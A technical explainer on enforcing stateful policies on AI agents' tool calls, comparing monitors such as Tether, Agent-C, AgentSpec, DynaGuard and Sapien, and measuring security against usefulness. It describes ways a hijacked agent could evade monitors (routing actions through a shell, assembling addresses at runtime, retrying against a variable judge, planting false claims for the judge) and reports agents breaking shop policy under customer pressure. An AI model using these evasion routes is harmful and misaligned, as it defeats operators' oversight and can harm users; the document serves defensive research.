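No values make this true, so the permit has no effect.

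InfoQ reports that a policy set with temporal conditions can no longer be analysed this way. A tool that checked only single requests would also miss the refund conflict. If it treated *t* and *u* as independent fields, it would report that *t* = 1 and *u* = 0 allows a payment. It would need to model how list_transactions affects both fields to show that this combination never occurs. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026) reports that Amazon's Greenlight service uses automated reasoning to examine agents' access controls. Greenlight would have to analyse sequences of calls to catch conflicts like this one.

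Tether's designers recovered some of this ability for stateful rules by building their policy language in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. *Tether* reports proofs of four properties that hold for every policy in the language:

- Adding a rule to a policy can't reverse a refusal by an existing rule.
- Nothing in a policy can override a refusal by a policy that it requires.
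- The order in which an author lists the rules doesn't affect the verdict.
- A refused action leaves the monitor's state unchanged.

The last property matters because deleting a file resets its label to the least restrictive one. If a refused deletion also reset the label, a hijacked agent could propose deleting the sensitive server inventory and, after the refusal, upload the intact file as public data. AgentCore, by contrast, records refusals as errors, and a lock can respond to them.

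Tether can also check a particular policy. The operator describes a bad state, such as secret data in the agent's context. A language model then writes either a proof that the agent can't reach that state or a sequence of actions that reaches it, and Lean checks the answer. In the basic proof for secrets, the context's label *T* starts no higher than "sensitive", which ranks just below "secret". Only reading a file or receiving network data can raise *T*, and the policy blocks both when the data is labelled secret. Combining two labels that are no higher than "sensitive" can't produce "secret", so *T* stays below "secret" however many actions the agent takes.

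The designers proved seven such guarantees for their 24 rules, including that the agent can't gain administrator privileges after reading sensitive or untrusted data. They rechecked the guarantees as they revised the policy, so they would notice if loosening a rule to reduce false blocks broke a guarantee.

A policy that refused everything would satisfy all seven guarantees, so an operator also has to check that useful actions remain possible. The same method could do this if the operator declared a completed refund to be the "bad" state. A counterexample would then show a way to make the refund, and a proof would mean that the rules block it.

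### Trying a rule without enforcing it

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how to test a rule on live traffic. The gateway evaluates the rule on each request and logs the result, but enforces only the active rules. It also counts decision flips, the requests whose verdict would change if the operator activated the rule. AWS says a sustained count of zero means activating the rule won't block current traffic. An operator can also put a whole policy engine into log-only mode, but this suspends all existing protections.

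The gateway compares each trial rule with the active rules but not with other trial rules, so it can miss the refund conflict. Suppose no active rule permits payments, and an operator tests the unlock and lock rules together. The agent has just listed transactions and proposes the correct refund.

| Rules added to the active ones | Verdict on the refund | Decision flip? |
|---|---|---|
| none | refuse | |
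| unlock | allow | yes |
| lock | refuse | no |
| both | refuse | The gateway doesn't test this. |

The unlock appears useful and the lock appears harmless, but activating both leaves every refund blocked. Activating the unlock first and continuing the lock's trial would reveal the problem, because the trial would then show the lock changing every refund from allowed to blocked.

A trial can also exaggerate how often a stateful rule would refuse calls, because the calls it would have refused still run and enter the history. For example, suppose the limit is three payments in five minutes and an agent proposes one payment a minute for an hour. In the trial, the first three payments pass and the other 57 count as flips, because the payments that keep running keep the window full. If the gateway enforced the limit, it would refuse only 30 of the 60, because refused payments wouldn't count toward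 the limit.

A trial, like a replay of recorded runs, can't show how the agent would respond to a refusal. It also reveals little about attacks if the traffic contains none, so an operator should add some test attacks.

### Drafting rules from a written policy

Many companies already have written procedures for their staff, and Amazon's drafting tool translates these into Dogwood. AWS describes four steps:

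1. A language model splits the document into separate rules.
2. The tool sets aside rules that Dogwood can't express.
3. The model translates the rest, using the names and fields of the agent's tools.
4. Dogwood's compiler checks each translation and returns any errors to the model, which tries again a limited number of times.

The tool returns each policy with the sentence it came from, along with the rules it set aside. For example, it sets aside "exercise sound professional judgment" because the phrase doesn't describe any particular call. It also sets aside an instruction to remove a Social Security number from a note, because the monitor can only allow or refuse a call, not edit it. Other rules fail because Dogwood has no calendar of bank holidays and can't apply a daily limit across several sessions.

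Vague wording is harder to catch because it can produce a valid rule with the wrong meaning. AWS's guidance on Dogwood and Cedar includes examples.

| Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| after a transfer | whether a failed attempt counts |
| recently | how long ago |
| no more than three transfers per hour | whether the limit applies to each caller or each account |
| when A or B and C | whether C is necessary when A is true |

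It can also be unclear whether a refused call counts as an "attempt". According to AWS's article, a limit based on request events counts refused calls, but according to AWS's documentation, the gateway records them as errors instead. An operator who wants refused calls to count should test whether the rule counts them before relying on it.

The compiler checks that a policy is well formed and that the tools and fields it names exist. When AWS's tools draft a stateless Cedar policy, Cedar Analysis also looks for conditions that can never be true and rules that allow or refuse everything. AWS describes no equivalent step for Dogwood and leaves the document's owner to judge whether a policy means what its author intended.

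Comparing each sentence with its translation doesn't show how the policies combine. One of AWS's sample sentences says not to start a transfer unless the caller has verified their identity for that account in the past 15 minutes. The tool turns this into a permit for transfers after verification, which works as long as no other permit covers transfers. If another sentence said that customers may transfer up to $1,000 a day, and the tool turned it into a second permit, transfers within that limit would no longer require verification. A forbid with an exception for verified callers would keep the requirement. The tool uses that form for another sample rule, which requires a supervisor's approval for refunds over $500.

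## Enforcing a rule and handling a refusal

After writing and testing a rule, an operator must decide where to check it and what should happen when the agent proposes a forbidden call. For example, a rule might allow the agent to pay only someone who recently paid the user. The operator could put this rule in the model's instructions, check it in the harness or at a gateway in front of the tools, or rely on the operating system to restrict what the agent's programs can do.

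### Four places for a check

| Place | Information available | What can get past it | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | everything in the model's context | any call, because the model may not follow the rule | whoever writes the instructions, though other text can weaken their effect |
| Hook in the harness | each call, its result and the end of the task | calls made outside the harness, for example by a script | the agent's developer and anyone else who can edit its code |
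| Gateway | the traffic routed through it and the caller's identity | traffic that takes another route | security staff, who need not be the agent's developers |
| Operating system | files opened, programs started and servers contacted | harmful use of permitted files and servers | the machine's administrator |

A rule in the prompt is the easiest to write and the least reliable. A user with a good reason, or a document with hidden instructions, can get a model to break its rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated shop, where a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, tried to make the refund even though its instructions included the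 shop's policy against this. Newer models may follow such rules more consistently, but a prompt still provides no check outside the model.

A hook is code that the harness runs at a fixed point in the agent's loop. *AGENTSPEC* describes hooks for LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. They run before each tool call, after each result and when the agent finishes. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) instead modifies the software libraries that agents use to contact their models, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. When a model's response contains a tool call, the modified library pauses the agent and waits for a verdict. AEGIS can't stop calls that the agent's code makes without going through that library.

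Extensions create a similar gap. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, warn that a plugin, an external tool server or a helper agent can let an agent do more than its user expected. Their harness sends all calls from these extensions through one permission check. If a hook runs on the same machine as the agent, a coding agent that can edit any file there could also edit the hook.

A gateway runs separately from the agent, so people other than the agent's developers can control its rules. Google's *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a gateway that lets a company's security administrators set rules for all its agents in one place. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a company can keep the gateway and its plain-language rules in a central project. Agents from other projects then follow only the central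 rules, so their developers can't loosen a rule by writing another one locally.

A gateway that handles only tool traffic misses calls to tools that run inside the agent's own program. Google's gateway also sits between the agent and its model, so it can find these calls in the model's responses. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* explains that Google's managed services route agents' traffic through the gateway automatically. An operator running agents elsewhere has to make sure their traffic can't bypass the gateway.

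The operating system can block access to a file whether the agent uses a file tool, a command or a script. But it can't distinguish a correct refund from a theft, since both look like an encrypted connection to the same bank, and it has no record of what the user asked for. Operating-system limits therefore suit fixed boundaries, such as a folder of passwords that no task should access, better than rules about what a user has approved. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents on 89 tasks under security restrictions of varying severity. Some tasks are blocked by design because they require the agent to attempt privileged operations that the restrictions deny.

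### Why a shell weakens rules about tool names

Suppose an operator forbids an agent from calling send_email after read_inbox but also gives it a shell, a tool that runs any command. After calling read_inbox, the agent can still send email through the shell, because the history records the call as "shell" and the rule blocks only send_email. The agent could also read the inbox through the shell, which wouldn't trigger the ban on send_email.

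The operator could ban the shell, as Sankar and colleagues do in their test on DTap. Their monitor refuses any tool whose effects it can't determine, and calls to such tools made up 13 percent of those it stopped during attacks. Banning the shell is safe, but it would make most coding agents useless.

Another option is to inspect the text of each command. In *AGENTSPEC*, one test agent has a single tool that runs Python programs, so the rules have to search the code. One rule triggers a user review if a program contacts a website outside an approved list and also prints or writes something. An attacker could probably evade a simple text search by having the program assemble the address from pieces as it runs.

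The designers tested these rules with requests for 25 kinds of risky code. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79 percent). The share rises to 91 percent without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. On review, the designers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs meant to contain a side-channel weakness, which leaks secrets through clues such as timing. The designers wrote the rules from descriptions of these same risks, so unfamiliar attacks would probably get through more often.

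Text patterns can also match harmless commands. Yuan and colleagues use 22 patterns to detect attacks such as destructive database commands. Their monitor blocked all 48 attacks in a set they assembled, but also 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were ordinary database queries containing the word "or", which attackers often use to bypass a condition. Tether instead runs each command in a sandbox and checks its effects.

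### Responses to a forbidden call

| Response | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse silently | reveals nothing about the policy | The agent may believe that the call succeeded. |
| Refuse with a reason | helps the agent correct a mistake | also helps a hijacked agent find what is permitted |
| Hide the tool | keeps the agent from planning around a tool it can't use | can't express limits on arguments |
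| Ask a person | allows legitimate exceptions | takes time and attention |
| End the session | stops further attempts | can leave a task half finished |
| Produce a different call | lets the task continue | The new call may not be what the user wanted. |

If send_money returned nothing after a refusal, the agent might tell the user that Dana had received the refund. A monitor should at least report that the call did not run. Sankar and colleagues compared this minimal message with one that also names the broken rule and gives a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. The hint reduced repeated attempts and helped agents recover more often.

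Models respond very differently to refusals. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that could refuse when its documents didn't contain the answer to a question. For three models, including Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, the tool's refusal raised the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer from 24.4 to 83.7 percent, while an instruction in the prompt raised it only to 32.3 percent. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the refusal raised the share only from 1.4 to 3.2 percent, while the prompt instruction raised it to 17.3 percent. These refusals were about missing information, not permissions. A model that ignores a monitor's refusal still can't run the call, but it might give the user a false account of what happened, so operators should test their refusal messages on the model they use.

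Hiding a tool means leaving it off the list that the harness gives the model. This works for a rule that locks a whole tool, but not for the refund rule, which permits send_money for only some payees. It also can't replace a check on each call, because models sometimes call tools that aren't on their list. In the tests by Sankar and colleagues, the monitor stopped 551 invalid calls, nearly all from phone-company agents trying to use tools that belonged to the customer's device.

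When a call needs a person's approval, the monitor developed by Yuan and colleagues suspends the agent, which prevents it from looking for another way to proceed in the meantime. The agent runs no tools and generates no more text until a reviewer, who can see the call's full arguments, allows or blocks it. The program checks for an answer every two seconds and waits up to five minutes.

Ending the session does not undo earlier calls. In an example from *AGENTSPEC*, a robot is told to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The rule stops the robot just before it pours, when it is already holding the full mug. Similarly, a bank's agent might be stopped after closing one account but before opening its replacement. The model's provider can also interrupt a task. In *Permission Denied*, safety refusals from Claude models ended the trials in which they occurred, and an operator's policy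 can't override these refusals.

Refusing to act is sometimes dangerous, for example when a self-driving car is too close to the vehicle ahead. In such cases, AgentSpec rules can substitute an action chosen in advance, such as increasing the following distance. In simulated law-breaking scenarios, the car obeyed the relevant traffic rule in every run.

A monitor can also search for a small correction to the refused call. Sankar and colleagues give the example of an account that has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget. When the agent proposes spending 70, the monitor can suggest 40 if the task allows a smaller amount. It returns a correction only with a computer-checked proof that the policy permits it. In a test on 252 recorded refusals caused by an argument's value, they found a permitted correction for 88. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents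 never received the corrections, so the test doesn't show how many more tasks they would have completed with them. The proof can't establish what the user wants, so someone has to specify beforehand which changes are acceptable.

### Agent-C's "before" rule

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C to make the model itself produce a different call. They tested it on τ-bench, where a shop's policy requires the agent to identify a customer before doing anything else. In one task, a customer named Sofia Li gives an order number and asks to return a camera. An agent that immediately opens the order could reveal its details to anyone who knows the order number.

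Agent-C prevents this with a "before" rule. Here is a slightly simplified version with shorter names:

```
before(
    get_order(order=o), True,
    f: find_user(email=.*),
    output(f) != "not found" && state(owner(o)) == output(f)
)
```

The first line inside the brackets gives the restricted call and the condition under which the rule applies, where "True" means always. The second line gives the call that must come earlier, which can use any email address. The last line requires that the lookup found a customer and that this customer owns the order. The word "state" marks a fact that Agent-C reads from the shop's database, so a rule can use information that isn't in the history.

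Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic. Let Tₜ be the tool used in call number t, oₜ its order number and yₜ its output. The rule becomes

∀t (Tₜ = get_order → ∃s < t (Tₛ = find_user ∧ yₛ ≠ "not found" ∧ owner(oₜ) = yₛ)).

The rule requires every call that opens an order to follow a successful lookup of that order's owner. Before a proposed call *c* runs, Agent-C adds it to the history *h* and uses Z3, an SMT solver, to check whether *h·c* could still be part of a session that satisfies all the rules.

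| History | Proposed call | Could the session still comply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | open Sofia's order | no, because no lookup came first | discard |
| empty | look up Sofia's email | yes | run |
| Sofia identified | open another customer's order | no, because the owner doesn't match | discard |
| Sofia identified | open Sofia's order | yes | run |

The language also has an "after" rule, which might require an agent to close every file it opens. Agent-C lets the agent open a file, because the agent could still close it later. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C uses Z3 to check whether the session may end. If a file is still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error, but it can't make the agent close the file.

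### Generating a different call

A language model writes a tool call one small piece at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Agent-C uses these probabilities when it has access to them:

1. The model generates the name of a tool.
2. It generates the arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C erases that argument and the model tries again.
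3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C reads the necessary facts from the database and runs the solver.
4. If the call could not be part of a compliant session, Agent-C erases it back to the tool's name. It then penalizes the rejected choice and lets the model generate another.
5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message to the context, and the model continues from there.

Suppose the model gives a 70 percent probability to opening the order, 20 percent to looking up the customer and 10 percent to writing a reply. If the penalty removed the first option, the probability of the lookup would rise to 20/30, or about 67 percent. The model would then probably take the missing step without first receiving a refusal.

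This works only with models whose full probabilities are available. Anthropic and OpenAI don't provide them, so for Claude and GPT-5, Agent-C discards a forbidden call and sends the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude at temperature zero, where a model usually gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the error message probably did more to change its behaviour than the repeated prompts did.

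With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the agent completed 42.1 percent of shop tasks when refused calls were erased and regenerated, compared with 36.5 percent with repeated prompts. Repeated prompts also required about two-thirds more generated text. But if an attacker has hijacked the model, the regenerated call may still serve the attacker, even though the rules permit it.

### What 100 percent conformance means

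Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 ordinary shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, plus 17 adversarial tasks in each setting, in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the policy. Across all the tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that kept to the policy from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. Claude carried out the customer's forbidden request in 5 of the 17 adversarial shop tasks without Agent-C, but neither model did so in any run with it.

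Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy.

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without | Utility with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The researchers report that overall utility rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. Averaging the results in the table over all 165 ordinary tasks gives lower figures but still a gain of about three points for each model, from about 66 to 69 percent for Claude and from about 61 to 64 percent for GPT-5. The agents may not have finished more tasks, because an unguarded agent gets no credit for a task it finishes if it breaks a rule along the way, so making it follow the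 rule can by itself raise utility.

The 100 percent score measures conformance to the researchers' translation of the policy into Agent-C's language. They proved that Agent-C blocks every call that breaks the translated rules, so a lower score would have indicated a bug. The proof doesn't show that the translation is correct. For example, the shop's written policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the printed rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool checks who owns the card, a refund to an attacker's gift card would count as conforming.

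The rule for changes that need the customer's approval has a similar weakness. It checks for an earlier call to a tool that records the approval, but the agent makes that call and could record an approval the customer never gave.

Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from the policy. On ordinary shop tasks, these rules gave the same conformance and utility as the handwritten ones. But the generated rule they print for opening a customer's profile requires only that the agent has identified some customer, while the handwritten rule requires that it has identified the customer whose profile it is opening. The generated rule could therefore let one customer see another's profile, and a test without adversarial customers would be unlikely to reveal this.

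### AgentSpec and DynaGuard on the same tasks

The researchers compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge text against a policy written in plain English. Each monitor rejected forbidden calls and returned an error message. The comparison on ordinary tasks used Qwen3-32B as the agent.

| Monitor | Shop conformance | Shop utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
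|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Like Agent-C, AgentSpec checks rules with ordinary code, so its lower conformance is mostly due to conditions missing from its rules. In one case with a smaller model, the agent identified a customer and then tried to open someone else's order, and AgentSpec had no rule checking that the order belonged to that customer. Kamath and colleagues attribute such failures to AgentSpec's language, which they say can't refer to facts held by the tools. But AgentSpec's conditions are Python functions, which could in principle query a database, so the comparison depends on the rules the researchers wrote as well as on the two languages. AgentSpec had slightly higher utility on the airline tasks.

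In Sofia Li's task, DynaGuard wrongly let the agent open her order before identifying her. It also rejected so many legitimate calls in the shop that the agent completed fewer tasks than with no monitor. In the adversarial shop tasks, the agent did what the customer wanted in 19.6 percent of runs with DynaGuard and 13.7 percent without it, though with only 17 tasks this difference could easily be due to chance. Ordinary tasks took about 333 seconds without a monitor, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard.

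### Asking a model to judge the call

DynaGuard is a small model from 2025, but companies now sell monitors based on more capable judges. Google released a preview of its semantic governance policies in November 2026. According to Google Cloud, a judge model reads the user's request, the conversation, the list of tools, the operator's rules and the proposed call. If the call breaks a rule or departs from the request, the gateway replaces the model's response with a refusal and a reason.

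One of Google's plain-English rules allows shipping requests only for addresses that have been "previously validated". This is an unlock rule, and the judge has to find the validation in the conversation. To write it in Dogwood, an operator would have to name the tool that validates addresses and the output field that contains the result.

Pogorelec recounts Google's example of a finance team's agent. The agent's one rule is that quarterly results may go only to company addresses until they are officially announced. The judge permits an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. When a document contains a hidden instruction to delete draft forecasts, the judge blocks the deletion because the user didn't ask for it. A rule in code could easily check the recipients' addresses, but it would be hard to write one that recognizes unreleased results the agent had reworded.

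A judge can also review what an agent writes. In *DynaGuard* (2025), a judge explains which rule a response broke, and the original model then writes a corrected version. Monitors that check only tool calls can't prevent harm in a reply, such as bad medical advice. In the DTap tests by Sankar and colleagues, attacks aimed at this kind of harm succeeded in 30.2 percent of customer-service and travel runs with their monitor and 41.0 percent without it.

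A judge can be wrong in unpredictable ways, which is the main objection to using one. Google warns that verdicts may vary and advises companies to try the judge in a mode that only logs its verdicts, and to keep their other controls. The judge also needs the relevant facts, so an operator has to put the date of the earnings announcement in the agent's instructions. It doesn't check responses that the model streams to the agent piece by piece, so an operator has to turn streaming off.

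Variable verdicts are especially risky if an agent can keep trying. Suppose a judge wrongly permits a forbidden call 2 percent of the time and each verdict is independent. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

A rule in code would refuse the same call every time unless something it depends on had changed, but a judge might allow the call on a later attempt. An operator who uses a judge should therefore also limit repeated attempts. An attacker could also try to mislead the judge, for instance by claiming in an email included in the conversation that an address has already been validated.

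Sankar and colleagues used a judge to look for broken rules in completed runs. They audited its verdicts and found that it had identified some requirements their written rules didn't cover. But it had also wrongly flagged 18 cases in which an agent turned on roaming for a customer whose phone was abroad. The policy allowed this, and the judge had missed the evidence that the monitor used.

An operator can combine coded rules with a judge, as Sapien does, by running a call only if both permit it. The judge can then catch harmful uses of permitted tools but can't allow a call that the rules forbid. However, either one can wrongly block a call that should have run.

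## What the restrictions cost in usefulness

Each additional check can block a legitimate call. Some of these false blocks make the task fail, and others delay it because the agent has to try again or a person has to answer a prompt. The rules also take work to write. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules, in 583 lines of code, to cover the 43 tools in their customer-service tests. A language model drafted the rules, and people corrected them by hand. For DTap, they also had to describe and review the effects of 199 tools.

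*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures usefulness and protection together. It tests agents acting as a shop's assistant against customers who try to talk them into breaking the shop's policy, and pairs each attack with similar requests that the policy allows. The combined score gives credit for refusing an attack in proportion to the agent's success on the matching requests, so an agent that refuses the attack but completes only half of those requests gets half the credit. The two defences tested made attacks somewhat less successful but did not consistently raise this score.

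How much a restriction reduces usefulness also depends on the task. The read-only monitor cut ordinary task success on DTap to 12.5 percent, but in the phone-company tasks, which rarely require changing anything, agents completed about 75 percent with or without it. In those tasks, the monitor reduced the success rate of attacks in the user's own messages from 55.1 to 2.4 percent.

### Small error rates over a long task

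A false-block rate that looks negligible for one call can affect many long tasks. If a monitor wrongly refuses a share *e* of legitimate calls, the chance that a task of *n* calls meets at least one false block is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* = 1 percent and *n* = 50, that is about 39 percent. Many of these tasks can still succeed, because the agent may find another way to proceed. If it recovers from a share *r* of false blocks, the chance that it gets stuck is

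1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

The table uses two recovery rates that Tiffany and colleagues measured for Sapien, 84 percent on long tasks and 31 percent on short ones.

| False blocks per call | 50-call tasks that meet one | Stuck if the agent recovers from 84% | Stuck if it recovers from 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 18% | 3% | 13% |
| 1% | 39% | 8% | 29% |
| 8.5% | 99% | 50% | 95% |

The first and last rows use error rates from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the judge that reviews commands in the company's coding agent. A fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, and a slower second check of the flagged calls reduced this to 0.4 percent. But the second check also raised the share of dangerous calls missed from 6.6 to 17 percent, measured on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

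Both formulas assume that false blocks are independent, which they usually aren't. A faulty rule tends to refuse the same call every time the agent proposes it. In Sapien's tests on AgentDojo, the monitor refused 54 calls across 388 runs. If those refusals had been independent, they would have affected about 50 runs, but they were concentrated in 20 tasks, 11 of which failed. *Permission Denied* reports a similar pattern for coding agents, where a few tasks accounted for most of the blocked actions. For a given error rate, fewer tasks have a call refused than the formulas predict, but those that do are harder to complete.

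Recovery also depends on whether the monitor gives the agent a reason for a refusal. In the customer-service tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents that received no reasons completed 68.9 percent of tasks, down from 72.7 percent, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. They carried out 34 of 620 refused actions after meeting the missing requirement, compared with 48 of 526 when agents received reasons. These recovery rates are far below Sapien's partly because many of the refusals were correct, so the agent had no permitted way to do what it had proposed.

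### What Sapien blocked

Most security tests plant an injection and count how often the agent obeys it, so the result depends on the model's resistance as well as the policy's strength. To measure the policy alone, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already hijacked the agent and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

They checked each combination of user task and attacker goal in up to four ways:

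1. If the policy forbids a tool that the attack needs, the attack fails.
2. If AgentDojo supplies a working sequence of calls for the attack and the policy permits it, the attack succeeds.
3. Otherwise, another model reads the policy and searches for a sequence that works.
4. The researchers decide the remaining cases by hand.

They also assumed that an attacker could fool every judge that reads untrusted text. This makes the test harsher than real conditions, where a model such as Opus 5 would resist most injections.

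The researchers paired AgentDojo's 97 short tasks with its attacker goals to make 949 attacks. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks that use 32 applications and more than 600 tools. It comes with no attacks, so the researchers wrote 212 that misuse the tools each task needs. They used four models from Google and Anthropic to compare Sapien with an allow-list that a language model wrote for each task.

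| Test | Attacks | Blocked by the allow-list | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon sample of 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The allow-list does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. For example, an attack that needs a payment tool fails if the user only asked for a summary. On Toolathlon, the attacker can usually work with the tools the task requires, so rules about the order and arguments of tool calls matter much more. Sapien still let through about a third of the attacks on Toolathlon.

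Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82.1 percent on AgentDojo and 84 percent on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of a text. In one Toolathlon task, the agent has to save a walking route to a file, and the attacker wants it to pass through dangerous construction sites. The policy can require the agent to write to that file, but only a judge could reject the route, and the test assumes that judges always fail. This group also includes requests that tell the agent to follow instructions in a document an attacker can edit.

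Needlessly loose policies accounted for 1.8 percent of the successful attacks on AgentDojo and 16 percent on Toolathlon. For example, some policies named the right folder but not the exact file, so the attacker could change other files there. The other 16.1 percent on AgentDojo came from unrestricted reading, which let a hijacked agent open a web address the attacker chose. A tighter rule could stop this but would also interfere with tasks that require the agent to find the right page.

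### What Sapien cost

Sapien's agents completed between 1 and 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than unrestricted agents, depending on the model. Agents with an allow-list completed up to 2 fewer. On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien came within 4 percent of the unrestricted agent's success rate. On the 20-task sample, it succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. These losses are small, but the Toolathlon figures don't include the effect of removing a tool that runs arbitrary Python programs. That tool would have been hard to restrict, and none of the agents in those tests had it.

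The failures mostly came from wrong guesses about the data, as with the London hotel. In another case, a user asked to update a "standing order" for rent, but the bank's records listed it as a one-time payment, so a judge rejected the change.

Sapien's larger cost was delay.

| Average time | No policy | Allow-list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task, Toolathlon | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |
| Writing the policy, Toolathlon | none | 28 s | 148 s |
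| Whole task, AgentDojo | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Writing the policy, AgentDojo | none | 18–23 s | 43–100 s |

Writing the policy took about two-thirds of the total time on AgentDojo but only a fifth on Toolathlon. Fixing a gap in a policy added another 74 to 196 seconds. The checks themselves took less than a millisecond per call unless they needed a judge. A user who wants one refund would notice an extra minute, but one who leaves an agent to work on a spreadsheet probably wouldn't.

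On Toolathlon, the monitor refused an average of 2.16 calls per task, and the agent got past 84 percent of these refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, it refused only 0.14 calls per task, but a permitted call followed just 31 percent of the refusals. Recovery was less common on AgentDojo because the monitor mostly refused the final change that the user had asked for, such as a new payment amount, and the agent had no other way to make it. An agent that can't open one file, by contrast, can often find the information elsewhere.

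### Why the finer policy sometimes finished more tasks

Sapien completed more tasks than the allow-list on Toolathlon and with two of the four models on AgentDojo, although a stricter policy should in principle complete fewer. One reason is that the model writing an allow-list tends to leave out a risky tool when the request doesn't clearly call for it, as with the emailed to-do list, while Sapien's policy writer can include the tool and restrict its arguments.

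The policy also works as a plan, because Sapien adds it to the agent's context, where the agent can see which steps should come next. On Toolathlon tasks that both agents completed, the agent with a Sapien policy needed 19.9 percent fewer model calls than the unrestricted agent, which offset part of the delay. Without the 148 seconds spent writing the policy, the average task would have taken 531 seconds, slightly less than with no policy. By contrast, agents with an allow-list sometimes kept requesting a missing tool until they reached a limit of 200 retries.

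Agent-C also made small gains in utility with stricter enforcement, although part of those gains may reflect how its designers scored rule-breaking. Sapien's results show that agents need not complete fewer tasks under a precise rule than under a crude one. The differences amount to a handful of runs, however, so they don't show that stateful rules generally make agents more capable.

### Planning around the rules

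Operators often let a person approve a call that the rules would otherwise refuse. This lets the agent continue the task but takes the person's attention. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons ignored this demand on attention. Researchers typically compared a restricted agent that had no approvals with an unrestricted agent, although in a real product the unrestricted agent would ask permission before every consequential call.

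They propose two measures. For a task *i*, let *vᵢ* be the number of calls that need a person's approval. The approval load is the sum of *vᵢ* over the tasks that the agent completes. The completion rate with at most *k* approvals is

TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *vᵢ* ≤ *k*) / (number of tasks).

TCR@0 therefore counts only tasks that the agent completes entirely on its own.

The agent Prudentia adds planning to FIDES, the system that hides untrusted data in variables. FIDES enforces rules about labels, but the model choosing the calls isn't given those rules, so it may open an untrusted email unnecessarily and then need approval for everything that follows. Prudentia gives the model information about which tools are restricted and how its context is currently labelled. Before opening a hidden variable, the model has to explain why it needs the contents and which calls it plans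 to make afterwards.

The order of tool calls can determine whether the agent needs approval. Suppose a user asks the four-tool assistant to email the accountant about a meeting and to summarize the inbox. The agent needs approval for the email if it reads the inbox first, but not if it sends the email first.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which marks it as trusted, so that the user doesn't have to approve each call that depends on it. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. The agent can skip the endorsement when it has no consequential calls left to make. In one test run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. The agent opened the untrusted text without asking, because it only had to report the answer.

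The table shows results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025.

| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with none | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Same agent with label checks | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

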